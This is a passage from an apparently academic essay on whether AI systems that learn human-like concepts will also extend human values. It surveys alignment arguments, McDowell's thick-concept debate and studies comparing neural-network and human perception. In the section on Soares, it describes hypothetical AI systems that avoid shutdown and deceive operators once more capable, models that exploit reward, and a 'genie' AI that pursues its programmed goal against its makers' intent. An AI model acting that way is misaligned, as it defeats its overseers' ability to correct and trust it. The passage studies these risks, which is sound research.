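A related argument applies even to an agent whose training went perfectly. An AI can test its model of the world by making predictions, and it can drop any concept that stops being useful. If it learned to model everything at the level of atoms, it might stop using the concepts "human" and "money" without its predictions getting worse. But a goal of protecting humans depends on the concept "human". The AI would have to replace that concept with another, and no prediction would show whether it had chosen the right one. In this sense values have no ground truth, meaning no independent fact to check them against.

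*Value generalisation theory of change* calls the underlying problem "model splintering". When a system moves to a new model of the world with new features, its old goals may no longer be well defined. The instruction "prevent human suffering" is meaningful even though nobody can define suffering down to the atomic level, because people know what it means in typical situations and have some idea how to extend it to new ones.

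Suppose the corridor game starts to include plastic tokens. An agent that has sought coins flawlessly must now either treat the tokens as coins or not, and its past successes don't determine which. This is the quus problem applied to a goal, and human-like concepts help with it. An agent that extends "coin" as people do will go on seeking what people would call coins. The argument from ground truth is therefore partly a reason to want AI systems with human-like concepts, so it partly undercuts the view that such concepts are irrelevant to goals.

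Ground truth is missing only for the step of adopting human judgments as one's own. What people would say about the tokens is an ordinary fact, so a system that predicts their judgments can be wrong, and asking another person will expose the error. But a system could predict all our judgments perfectly and still have different goals, without being mistaken about the world.

Developers can try to supply the missing correction themselves. Ramana Kumar's *Will capabilities generalise more* (2022), a collection of arguments on both sides, includes the reply that preference data "hit back" at bad goals just as the world hits back at bad predictions. In the comments, Wentworth repeats his point that such data are only a proxy, and objects that developers who plan to repair the proxy as they go would need another proxy to detect its failures. He adds that what people say they want, what they choose,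 how happy they report being at the time and what they prefer in hindsight all differ. Another commenter replies that people are inconsistent mainly about borderline cases, and reliably say that they don't want to be killed.

That is a good answer when people can foresee what will happen. Wentworth worries that an AI pushing hard for approval will seek out situations where they can't. Alex Turner, commenting as TurnTrout, questions whether the AI would pursue approval at all. He argues that feedback can change a network without necessarily making it aim for that feedback, just as human brains learn from reward but people don't generally devote their lives to maximizing it. If developers penalize an AI whenever they catch it lying, it may become honest, or it may learn something totally alien. After talking with Wentworth in person, Turner agreed that developers can't solve the problem just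 by watching whether an AI does good things, because they also need some theory for interpreting what they see.

People give an AI ongoing feedback about values, but it is less dependable than the feedback the AI gets from the world about facts. It covers only what people notice and understand, and it lasts only as long as they keep giving it. An AI that built bridges alone for a month would keep finding out whether they stood up, but its values might go unexamined the whole time.

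### Soares's free parameter

Soares gives the best-known version of this contrast in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), where he argues that capabilities generalize better than alignment. Many kinds of training teach an AI the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, because a simple logical structure underlies those lessons. He pictures good thinking as a well that systems slide into from many directions. What the system is trying to achieve remains a free parameter, and no comparable well draws it towards what we want. In the corridor, λ is such a parameter, since sharper eyesight and better planning would help an agent with any value of λ without changing that value.

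Soares also predicts a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities will extend to fields far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering, but its good behavior will not. He imagines a company whose systems answer moral questions correctly and let their operators shut them down. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then the systems become much more capable and start to avoid shutdown and deceive the operators when that is useful.

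His explanation is that almost any goal gives a capable planner a reason to survive, and this reason will overcome a trained reflex of accepting shutdown. That seems plausible if accepting shutdown is only a reflex. But if remaining under human control is one of the system's goals, better planning should help it do so. Soares has to assume that training mostly produces the reflex, and the image of a well doesn't establish that. He needs something like Bushnaq's account of why training misses the intended goal.

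Two of the replies that Kumar collects bear on this. The first is that alignment may only require pointing a system to knowledge it already has. Training GPT-3 cost millions of dollars, while fine-tuning it to summarize text cost only thousands. This is good evidence that a little training can redirect a capable model, but weaker evidence that the training directs it to the intended concept, since directing it to approval would presumably take little training too. The second reply is that abilities may not improve suddenly. If companies work hard on every valuable field, progress in each should be fairly smooth, and developers could test their methods on slightly weaker systems before relying on them for slightly stronger ones. That would keep each out-of-distribution step small, as Carlsmith hopes to do.

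Soares's main evidence for the sharp turn is human evolution. A commenter on Kumar's list replies, much as Carlsmith does, that natural selection could shape only simpler desires, and adds that people have remained reasonably faithful to those. The commenter attributes any drift to a changed environment, not to greater intelligence. But human intelligence produced most of that change, including contraception. A capable AI could likewise create unfamiliar situations in which its goals diverge from ours.

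Soares also says in advance that good moral answers from language models would not reassure him. He argues by analogy that chimpanzees follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but an enhanced chimpanzee is no more likely than an enhanced squirrel to give up its hunger drive and eat purely for the sake of genetic fitness. He admits that most of the early warning he expects is evidence people have already seen. His position is honest, but it means that good behavior before the turn can't count for or against his prediction, so nearly all the support for it has to come from the theory.

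### The genie that knows

The last argument has a slogan, "the genie knows, but doesn't care", from a 2013 essay by Rob Bensinger. It is a reply to the view that a superintelligent machine could not badly misread our wishes, because a machine stupid enough to do so would be harmless. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* restates the argument with an AI that is programmed to make humans happy and puts everyone on a dopamine drip. When people protest, the AI understands them and correctly concludes that its programmers now regard the goal as a mistake, but it carries on because they didn't program it to want what they want.

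The wall-seeker is a modest genie of this sort. Tell it that the developers meant it to get the coin, and it will agree.

Bensinger also argues in his essay that a superintelligence could work out what its makers really valued, but they have to write its first goals before it exists, so they can't ask it how. This was a serious problem for anyone who expected to write an AI's goals by hand, but it is less serious for language models, given the order of learning that Carlsmith describes.

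In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) separates the problem of specifying a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would from the problem of getting an AI to care about maximizing it. Barnett argues that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger used to present both as hard. He takes GPT-4 as evidence that the first was easier than they had suggested, because it gave sensible answers to ethical questions and followed what people meant more than what they literally said. He says he isn't claiming that GPT-4 cared about human values. He also points out that Bensinger's genie cares too much about the function its programmers wrote and ignores what they meant by it. If developers could replace that function with a model's open and fairly human judgments, a genie that pursued it faithfully would be much safer.

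How much safer this is depends on the genie, since a powerful one might exploit the judge's errors, as Millidge warns. But Barnett seems to have shown that "the AI will know what we want" matters more than the slogan implies, provided people can access and use that knowledge.

Barnett also addresses the second problem in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*. He accepts that GPT-4 might merely predict human morality without caring about it, but finds this less plausible than the simpler explanation that its alignment generalizes naturally, as one might expect from a human. However, a model that only wanted reward would give equally good answers, just as it would produce the good behavior that Carlsmith cites. If that model and one that cared about morality would each give a good answer 95% of the time, a good answer doesn't change the odds between them. Barnett's conclusion therefore depends on how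 likely each kind of model was to begin with, which Bushnaq and Soares dispute.

Better evidence would come from cases where a model that cares about a value would act differently from one that only understands it. *Alignment will happen by default* (2025) cites an experiment in which system prompts that strongly discouraged insider trading reduced it to nearly zero. By contrast, *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* (2026) describes models that understand how their training will reward them and take extreme actions to get the reward, whatever the developers intended. It also suggests that a model with robust values before such training might not do this.

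All these arguments depend on the assumption that an agent can understand a concept without caring about what it describes. That is plainly true of coins, since a person can know what a coin is without wanting one. It is less obvious that someone could tell cruel acts from kind ones in every new case, exactly as we do, and still see no reason to avoid cruelty. If that is impossible, the wall-seeker would be a poor model of an agent that shares our concept of cruelty.

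## The case that values can be extended only from within a human outlook

In *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), the philosopher John McDowell argued that people may be unable to tell which acts fall under a concept like cruelty unless they understand why anyone cares about it. He was arguing against non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgments express attitudes such as approval rather than beliefs that could be true or false. Non-cognitivists have often split the meaning of a word like "cruel" into a neutral description of a kind of act and disapproval of it.

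Philosophers now call concepts like cruelty, courage and rudeness "thick" because they seem to describe and evaluate at once, and call concepts like good and wrong "thin". McDowell didn't use the term "thick", but Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, traces the standard argument about thick concepts to McDowell's paper and reconstructs it step by step.

### McDowell's outsider

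If the two-part account is right, the neutral part of a virtue concept alone settles which acts the word applies to. An anthropologist studying a close-knit community with its own conception of some virtue could then learn to predict how people there would apply their word for it to new cases, without sharing their admiration for those acts or even trying to make sense of it. McDowell doubts that this is always possible. Where it isn't, no neutral part of the concept settles what the word applies to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives the example of somebody who can't adopt, even in imagination, the kind of sexual morality in which things are called "lewd". Many people find it hard to believe that such a person could work out what else the word covers.

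McDowell explains this by suggesting that the acts may share no neutral feature, an idea philosophers call shapelessness. He accepts that two acts can't differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some neutral respect, such as how much they hurt or what the agent knew. But this doesn't imply that all cruel acts share a neutral feature. Someone could have a very long list of cruel acts, accurately described in neutral terms, and still not know which other acts belong on it.

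The pupil who wrote 1004 after 1000 also had a list, and he continued it in his own way. Most people continue a number series the same way because they share human reactions. McDowell's argument implies that for values, those shared reactions include people's concerns, so a learner that didn't understand these concerns would lack what it needed to extend values as people do.

### Learning "cruel" from a list

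Suppose the anthropologist tries to learn "cruel" from neutral descriptions. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes cases from other philosophers that show how hard this would be. Kicking a dog is cruel, so she might begin with the rule that cruel acts cause bodily pain. But teasing a sensitive person can be cruel, and so can forgetting to invite somebody to a party. If she widens the rule to include any distress, it also covers a spinal tap, in which a doctor puts a needle into a patient's lower back, and people don't normally call that cruel.

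She adds an exception for distress that does the sufferer good. This helps with another case, where an adult won't share chocolate with a young child who desperately wants it. Refusing might be cruel, but it can be kind if the adult is worried about the child's teeth. If somebody then hurts the child's feelings, it becomes kinder to share the chocolate in spite of her teeth. The rule would now need a clause on how much comfort outweighs how much tooth decay. Someone who understands kindness can usually judge the particular case, but the anthropologist has to add another clause each time she meets an exception.

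Croom, in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, makes a similar argument about courage. Suppose we define courage as strength and determination in the face of conflict. A man who wants to read in a hospital room full of crying babies, and slaps each of them to make it stop, fits the definition but isn't courageous. Croom adds that requiring a suitable absence of foolishness won't help, because deciding what is suitable takes the evaluation that the definition was meant to leave out.

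These cases are good evidence that nobody can write a short neutral definition of cruelty, but weaker evidence that an outsider couldn't predict how people use the word. People recognize their friends' faces without being able to state a rule for it, and a learner that can absorb thousands of overlapping exceptions doesn't need to state one either. McDowell's point holds only if the outsider would fail in principle, however good their memory is. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature, and says that McDowell claims only to remove a prejudice against it.

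### Does a learnable word need a pattern?

The non-cognitivist R. M. Hare thought an outsider could predict how people will apply a value concept to new cases. He said a hard-bitten man who doesn't value kindness can see that a new example is very like the old ones and predict that people who do value kindness will call it kind. Blomberg replies that Hare assumes kind acts are alike in some value-neutral way, which is what McDowell questions. Hare also takes McDowell to be arguing that the outsider must share people's admiration. McDowell explicitly denies this and requires only that the outsider try to make sense of that admiration.

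Simon Blackburn, also a non-cognitivist, conceded much more in his reply to McDowell, *Rule-Following and Moral Realism* (1981). According to Blomberg, Blackburn accepted that some evaluative concepts have no neutral shape but denied that this is a problem for non-cognitivists, since many different things can provoke the same attitude. He later gave "funny" as an example. On his account, consistency requires us to worry when we react differently to two things and can't find any difference between them, but it doesn't require everything we react to in one way to belong to a single neutral kind. By 1998 he said that cruelty and courage do have a neutral shape, because we know roughly what sort of behavior each word applies to. Concepts with a shape are also easier to teach, which is a reason to expect most concepts to have one.

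Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, argue that there has to be a pattern. They begin with an example of someone whose moral verdict changes as she learns more neutral information. She hears that a man broke a promise and thinks he did wrong. When she learns that he broke it to save a life, she decides that he did right. Then she learns that many more people died as a result, and she goes back to her first opinion.

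Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out the rest of the case made by Jackson and his co-authors. People learn a moral word from a finite number of examples and then apply it correctly to new ones. Jackson and his co-authors think the best explanation is that the examples have something in common and people have learned to recognize it. The common feature may be enormously complicated. It may also be disjunctive, so that each act has at least one feature from a certain list but no feature on the list appears in every act. If right acts had nothing natural in common, they add, it would be incredible that people apply the word "right" so consistently.

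Tsu isn't convinced. If the pattern is simple, it's odd that nobody has stated it, and if it is enormously complicated, Jackson and his co-authors need to explain how people learn it. Tsu also points to other explanations of how people use words. In Eleanor Rosch's experiments, people recognized robins as birds more quickly than they did penguins, which suggests that they compare new cases with typical examples instead of checking for a feature that every bird has. Other researchers think people learn rules of thumb, such as "birds fly", along with a sense of when they don't apply.

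These alternatives damage the claim that every concept has a common feature. They do less to show that an outsider couldn't learn the concept, since she could pick up typical examples and rules of thumb too. Tsu's most useful point here is that similarity depends on a standard of comparison. Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals, but people call both jade, and whether they count as alike depends on which properties one compares. So even if Jackson and his co-authors are right that cruel acts form a pattern, that isn't enough, because grue things form a pattern too. The learner also needs an inductive bias that makes it pick the pattern people picked, and McDowell can say that, for the concept of cruelty, people get this bias from caring about suffering and humiliation.

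Väyrynen raises a different objection, that what McDowell noticed about values is true of many words. It is hard to say what all painful things have in common without using the idea of pain, and philosophers have never done very well at defining "horse" or "red" in other terms. If so, shapelessness is not special to values. McDowell might accept this, since he says much the same about arithmetic. But it makes his argument a weaker reason to think that values will be harder for machines to extend than other concepts, because networks have already learned to recognize horses without anyone being able to define "horse" for them.

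The outsider's failure also wouldn't prove that description and evaluation are inseparable. One proposal in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that "selfish" means roughly "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first". This definition has distinct descriptive and evaluative parts, but someone who understood only the descriptive part wouldn't know which instances count, because not every case of putting oneself first is selfish.

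### What a trained learner should do

These philosophers' views suggest different predictions about how neural networks behave, though none of them was trying to predict this. Researchers could train a network to learn "cruel" from a large set of neutral descriptions, each labeled by people, and then test it on kinds of acts that the set doesn't include, such as a new way of humiliating people online.

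- On McDowell's view, the network may do well with familiar kinds of cruelty, but it has no reliable way to extend the concept to the new kind. More examples of the familiar kinds won't help much.
- Jackson, Pettit and Smith would expect it to succeed if it has enough capacity and sufficiently varied examples, whether or not it has any idea why cruelty matters.
- Blackburn's view suggests that the answer depends on the concept. If cruelty has a neutral shape, the network can learn it from the acts. For a concept like "funny", it would do better to learn about the people who laugh.

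Unlike this network, a language model is trained on victims' complaints, excuses, apologies and arguments about whether something was really cruel, as well as descriptions of cruel acts. McDowell's outsider doesn't try to understand the community's concern, but a model that has to predict the next sentence of an apology may need to represent what the apology is for. If language models turn out to extend "cruel" as people do, McDowell's defenders can therefore say that the models weren't outsiders.

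That reply would be fair if they had an independent way to tell insiders from outsiders. Without one, they could take any machine's success as proof that it was an insider, and no result could count against them. A better test would be to train one model on acts and labels alone and another on the same acts and labels with people's reasons added, then compare their judgments of unfamiliar acts. If McDowell is right, the reasons will matter most where the new acts look least like the old ones.

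### Neutral concepts in strange cases

In *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values*, Robert Miles extends the argument to concepts that don't seem evaluative. He is responding to a proposal called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which aims to make an AI report truthfully what it knows. ELK's designers hoped to avoid teaching the AI human values. They would train it on factual questions such as "Is the diamond on the pedestal?", and people would then use its answers to judge its plans by their own values.

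Miles argues that this can't work for plans that lead to very strange situations. When people meet something sufficiently new, they revise their concepts, and how they revise them depends on what they care about. Purely factual questions are designed to leave out what people care about. An AI could therefore learn all our present concepts accurately and still be unable to predict how we would later revise them.

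The history of the word "dead" is an example, though not one he gives. For a long time, a person whose heart was beating counted as alive. Then ventilators began to keep hearts beating in patients whose brains had permanently stopped working. In 1968 a Harvard committee proposed counting such patients as dead, partly because of the burden on families and hospitals and the need for organs to transplant. Someone who knew every earlier use of "dead" but not what people wanted from the concept would have had trouble predicting this.

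Some revisions, however, are driven by new facts. Biologists stopped classing whales as fish because of discoveries about whales, and an AI could presumably make the same revision without knowing much about human values. Miles's claim is most persuasive when people know all the relevant facts and still have to decide how to classify something.

If Miles is right about those cases, a system can't keep agreeing with us about concepts in strange enough cases without some knowledge of our values. The carry-over inference overlooks this connection. Agreement about cases like the patient on the ventilator would then be good evidence that a system understands what we value, while tests on ordinary photographs would provide little evidence either way. But the system would only need to know our values and wouldn't have to adopt them.

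### Being able to and being disposed to

Carlsmith's account of "human-like philosophy" centers on this distinction. When philosophers ask what knowledge is, or what makes an act right, they propose a general answer and test it on unusual cases. If the answer conflicts with people's intuitions, philosophers either change the answer or give up an intuition. They hope to reach reflective equilibrium, where principles and intuitions fit together. Carlsmith sees this as a method for out-of-distribution generalization. An AI that tries to be honest will face decisions that no human has faced, and it will have to extend the concept of honesty to them.

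To do this well, he says, an AI must be able to do the kind of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection, and must be disposed to do that kind rather than another. The capability may arrive later than researchers would like, since they may want help from weaker systems first, but he worries more about the disposition. Very different kinds of creatures might converge on good ways to assess whether a new technology is safe, so an AI may learn those ways from many sorts of training. But ethical reasoning may be more specific to humans. Ethics also lacks ground truth, since agreement among philosophers doesn't show that they are right.

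He thinks developers can still make progress. They could train AI systems on examples of people extending a principle to a real case, which he prefers to the broad theorizing in most academic papers. They could also let the systems reflect on their ethical views in a contained setting and see what views they reach. He doesn't think every safety problem is this subtle. An AI doesn't need sophisticated philosophy to classify killing everyone as undesirable, though it may need some to decide what counts as manipulation.

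Whether an AI can have the capability without the disposition depends on how one reads McDowell. He asks only that an outsider try to make sense of a community's concern, not that she share it. If she had to share it before she could extend the community's concepts, then any AI that could extend "cruel" as we do would already care about cruelty. Bernard Williams, who developed the idea of thick concepts, also thought that an insightful observer could anticipate how people use a concept without sharing their values, if she grasped its point in imagination. Blomberg complains that nobody has explained clearly what it means to grasp the point of a value without accepting it.

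The complaint is reasonable, but people often seem to understand a value without sharing it. A talented bully finds new ways to be cruel because he understands exactly what will humiliate his victim. McDowell's defenders might say that the bully learned this by growing up among people and being hurt himself, and perhaps no machine could learn it any other way. Even then, understanding cruelty from the inside doesn't guarantee any wish to avoid it. McDowell's argument is therefore a better reason to think that AI systems need to understand human concerns than to think that understanding will make them good.

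### Whose outlook?

McDowell's example was the outlook of one fairly cohesive community, but there are many such communities. Tsu describes an elderly man who puts on colorful costumes and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer would recognize this as filial piety, while somebody from elsewhere might have no idea why the word "piety" applies. Carlsmith acknowledges that people may differ both in their values and in how they would extend those values on reflection. He compares the question "whose version of philosophy?" to the more familiar "aligned to whom?" and doesn't try to answer either.

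People disagree more about the meanings of ordinary words than they realize. Martí and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked people how similar various animals were to one another and which features they had, and asked the same about politicians. They grouped the answers statistically to estimate how many versions of each concept exist in the population, and found at least ten to thirty versions of even common nouns. If ten versions were equally common, two people picked at random would share one only a tenth of the time. Yet people tended to assume that others meant what they did.

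*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad and colleagues, 2018) is the largest study of moral choices. Visitors to a website saw a self-driving car that was about to crash and chose which of two groups it should spare. The groups differed in number, age, sex, social status and similar features. The researchers collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest overall preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing young characters was 49 percentage points higher than the probability of sparing old ones, which means that roughly three choices in four favored the young. But this preference was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries and much stronger in a group that included much of Latin America.

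The two studies measure disagreement on different scales, so they can't show that people agree more about penguins than about whom to save. If anything, the results suggest more variation in word concepts, and less in moral preferences, than one would expect. The visitors also weren't a representative sample of humanity, and a three-to-one split may partly reflect people who would answer differently on another day.

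The disagreements do differ in kind. Two people can disagree about whether to think of a penguin as heavy and still point to the same bird at the zoo. In the crash scenarios, people who choose differently agree about which character is the child and which is the old man, but they want different things to happen, much like the two agents with their coin.

This makes "human-like values" a less definite phrase than "human-like concepts". A network whose concept of a penguin falls within the human range will usually sort birds well enough for anyone's purposes. That standard is much less useful for a car that has to choose whom to spare, because the human range includes opposite choices. Averaging people's answers doesn't solve the problem, because a car that spared the young in exactly three crashes out of four would match the pooled answers very well but might not do what any particular person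 wanted.

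## How human-like the perception and concepts of neural networks are

The argument that human-like generalization carries over from concepts to goals and values starts from the claim that a trained network groups new things much as people do. Many networks match people on ordinary photographs, but this is weak support for the claim, because very different rules can give the same answers on those photographs. *How monkeys carve up the visual world* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of a flamingo in one group and a tuna in the other. This grouping fits both "bird or fish" and "flies or swims", but the two rules disagree about a penguin, which is a bird that swims and can't fly.

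### Four ways to measure agreement

The simplest measure is how accurately people and networks name familiar objects in distorted photographs, such as ones that are blurred, noisy or reduced to outlines. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 90 people on 17 kinds of altered image in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, and the person chose one of 16 categories, such as chair or dog. The exposure was short because most image networks process a picture in a single pass, whereas people with more time can process it further.

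Two learners can be equally accurate and still make quite different mistakes, so researchers also measure error consistency. They take the share of images, c, on which a person and a network are both right or both wrong, and compare it with e, the share they would expect by chance given how accurate each one is:

κ = (c − e) / (1 − e)

Suppose both get 95% of the images right. Then e = 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. If their mistakes never fall on the same image, they agree on 90% of the images, so c is 0.90 and κ is about −0.05. If half of their mistakes coincide, c is 0.95 and κ is about 0.47. κ reaches 1 only if they get exactly the same images wrong.

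In an odd-one-out test, a person or model picks which of three objects is least like the other two, and there is no right answer. A model that guessed at random would match a person's choice a third of the time. On one large collection of everyday objects, even a perfect model could match only about two thirds of choices, because people disagree. From enough choices, researchers can work out how similar a person or model judges any two objects to be. Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems judge the same pairs of things to be similar.

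Word extension comes closest to the case of Wittgenstein's pupil. Researchers show a learner a word with some of the things it applies to, then see which new things the learner applies it to.

### A cat with the skin of an elephant

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether image networks recognize objects by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes, as many researchers had assumed. (CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, were then the standard design for images, and ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs.) The researchers used a program to repaint photographs of objects with the surfaces of other objects, so that shape and texture conflicted, as in a cat covered in elephant skin. They made 1,280 of these pictures, starting only from objects and textures that all four of their networks recognized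 correctly, and asked people to click on whatever they saw.

People went by shape rather than texture 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used network, did so 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. These percentages leave out answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture, because some of the pictures were hard for everyone. All four networks could recognize an ordinary photograph of a cat, but they relied heavily on texture, which people mostly ignore.

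Networks could rely on texture because it was often enough to identify the pictures in ImageNet. A network that could see only patches nine pixels wide had the correct label among its first five guesses for 70% of them. The researchers therefore repainted the whole collection in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which left the shapes mostly intact but made texture useless for identifying objects. A network of the same patch-based design scored only 10% on the repainted pictures. A ResNet-50 trained on them classified by shape 81% of the time when tested on images such as a cat with elephant skin. It was also more accurate than a ResNet-50 trained on the original pictures under almost every distortion except blur.

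Repainting the images separated shape from texture, just as new levels can separate the coin from the wall. But the result is also a problem for the carry-over inference, which depends on the idea that networks agree with people because their inductive biases resemble ours. Both networks had the same architecture, and whether they generalized like a person depended on the images they were trained on.

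### Patterns that people don't use

Carlsmith gives adversarial examples as a sign that image networks are partly alien. These are images changed in ways that make a network mislabel them, though the changes can be too slight for people to notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the network is often using patterns that people can't see but that do predict the label.

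They call these patterns features. Let x be a picture, and let its label y be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat. A feature f is any function that turns a picture into a number, scaled so that its average over all pictures is zero.

- A feature is *useful* if the average of y · f(x) is above zero by some margin, so that the feature tends to be positive for dogs and negative for cats.
- It is *robust* if this average stays above zero even when an adversary adds to each picture whatever small change δ makes y · f(x + δ) lowest.

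Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

To show that such features exist, the researchers altered pictures imperceptibly until a network misclassified them, then relabeled them to match its mistakes. A picture that anyone would call a dog might now be labeled "cat". They trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary pictures with the correct labels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, it got 63.3% right, where guessing would get 10%. In a harsher version, they gave every class the label of one particular other class, so that a network relying on what people can see would answer wrongly. The new network still got 43.7% right, which means it must have learned from the patterns people can't see.

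This doesn't account for every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that exploit predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one particular network, and Ilyas and colleagues had also allowed for other causes. People can sometimes see the patterns too. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people guessed which label a computer would give an adversarial image and did much better than chance on most of the images.

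The riddle in that title is the one about "grue". The network has found a way of sorting pictures that fits the training cases as well as ours does, and it isn't making a mistake by the only standard it was given. The two ways of sorting disagree only on pictures that somebody has constructed to make them disagree. That may seem a remote worry in image recognition, but it is less remote for an agent that searches thousands of options for the one that scores highest by its own standards, since the search may find such cases without any adversary.

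Making a network rely more on shape, as people do, can create another difference from human perception. In the 2021 tests by Geirhos and colleagues, networks trained to resist adversarial changes relied on shape more than nearly all the other networks. But rotating a picture by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by 50%.

### Human-like shape, different mistakes

By 2021, the best of 52 networks recognized distorted objects at least as accurately as people did on most of the tests. Training on far more pictures had helped most. The networks still made different mistakes from people, and most of them made much the same mistakes as one another. More accurate networks made more human-like mistakes on sketches, outlines, silhouettes, blurred pictures and the pictures with conflicting textures, but not on the other 12 kinds of image.

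Larger networks and new methods then nearly closed the gap with people in preference for shape. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) reported a record match with people's preference. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) came closer still in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* by turning image generators into classifiers. They added noise to a picture and had the generator restore it under different descriptions, such as "a bad photo of a dog". They took the description that gave the closest restoration as the generator's answer. Google's Imagen went by shape 99% of the time, compared with 92% to 99% for individual people.

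Jaini and colleagues also compared these systems on accuracy and error consistency across all 17 kinds of altered images. CLIP, in the table below, is a network trained to match pictures with their captions.

| System | Went by shape | Accuracy | Error consistency with people (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, trained and tested with added noise | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |
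| CLIP, one description per category | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 descriptions per category | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| Vision transformer, 22 billion parameters | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |

A system can share people's preference for shape and still differ from them in many other ways. The plain ResNet-50's preference for shape is far below the human level and Imagen's is slightly above the human average, but error consistency (κ) with people rises only from 0.21 for ResNet-50 to 0.31 for Imagen. People agree with one another considerably more. Adding noise to ResNet-50 made it rely much more on shape but made its mistakes slightly less like people's. Shape does seem to matter for pictures with conflicting textures, where *Beyond accuracy* (2020) found that κ rose from 0.066 to 0.195 as the preference for shape rose from 20.5% to 81.4%.

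The two rows for CLIP also make it hard to say which features a network "really" uses. The network is the same in both, but describing each category in 80 ways instead of one lowered its preference for shape from 80% to 57%. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, found something similar in language models that accept pictures. When asked to choose a label, these models went by shape between 53% and 74% of the time. Changing only the instructions could move one model's rate from 49% to 72%. The part that processes the picture kept information about both shape and texture, and the language part tended to suppress one of them. The model therefore had the information to group pictures by shape, as people do, but the wording of the question influenced whether it did.

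*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard image networks still relied mostly on texture, and that guidance from language during training moved them towards shape. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2026) say that reliance on texture and vulnerability to adversarial attack have persisted despite scaling. They got better results by training on images that imitate how a child's vision develops. Kul and Wills (2026) report in *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* that recent models match or beat people under conditions that suit machines, but do poorly on some real-world categories unless they get extra training or a list of labels made for the task.

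### Lizards among the plants

Tests with 16 everyday categories can't show whether a network also has the broader groupings that people use, such as living and nonliving things. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; later published in Nature) used odd-one-out tests to compare three levels of abstraction. The coarse test used three broadly different kinds of thing, and the fine test used three things from the same category. The class-boundary test measured whether a model could tell where one category ends and another begins.

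| Level | Agreement among people | Models before human-guided training | Models after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 61.9% | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% |
| Fine | 65.9% | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% |
| Class boundary | 89.2% | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% |

The best models were already as good as people at class boundaries, which is roughly what their training had rewarded. On the coarse test, the worst model did little better than guessing. It placed lizards near some plants and fruits because they had similar colors, textures or backgrounds. Models could score above the agreement among people because the researchers compared them with the majority's choice, and individual people often disagree with the majority.

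Muttenthaler and colleagues adjusted one network to imitate people's odd-one-out choices, then used it to label many new triplets for training the other models. After this training, the models represented lizards as more similar to other animals. Their uncertainty also matched people's hesitation more closely. On the coarse test, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

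Training models on human-like similarities helped with other tasks as well. It improved 32 of 40 results when the models had to learn categories from a single example each, and it raised accuracy on a set of especially misleading photographs by up to 9.5 percentage points. This is evidence that one kind of agreement with humans can lead to others. But all of these tasks are classification, so they don't test whether the benefit extends to goals.

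Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model that accepts pictures, did about as well as the better image networks did before the new training, or slightly better. Learning from language hadn't been enough to make it arrange pictures the way people do.

Matching people's similarity judgments may also not be enough for a network to learn as they do. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) compared 86 networks with people learning new categories of pictures from a few examples. Three earlier sets of human-aligned representations did not consistently help predict people's choices. Networks trained on both pictures and text predicted them better.

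### The same answer for different reasons

Two systems that pick the same odd one out may have compared different properties. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) examines the properties behind such choices. The researchers collected 4.7 million choices from each of two models, using the same triplets that earlier studies had shown to people. GPT-3.5 read descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 saw pictures. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of dimensions that would predict each system's choices, and settled on 66 for each model and for people. Most dimensions were easy to name, such as "animal-related" or "food-related".

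People, Gemini and GPT-3.5 shared 38 of the 66 dimensions at a correlation threshold of 0.2. Gemini had 42 dimensions that matched human ones at a threshold of 0.4, and GPT-3.5 had 31. People had dimensions for red, white and tubular things that the models lacked, while the models divided food into finer categories, such as vegetables and frozen treats. People sometimes chose by color when GPT-3.5 chose by meaning, such as whether things were protective.

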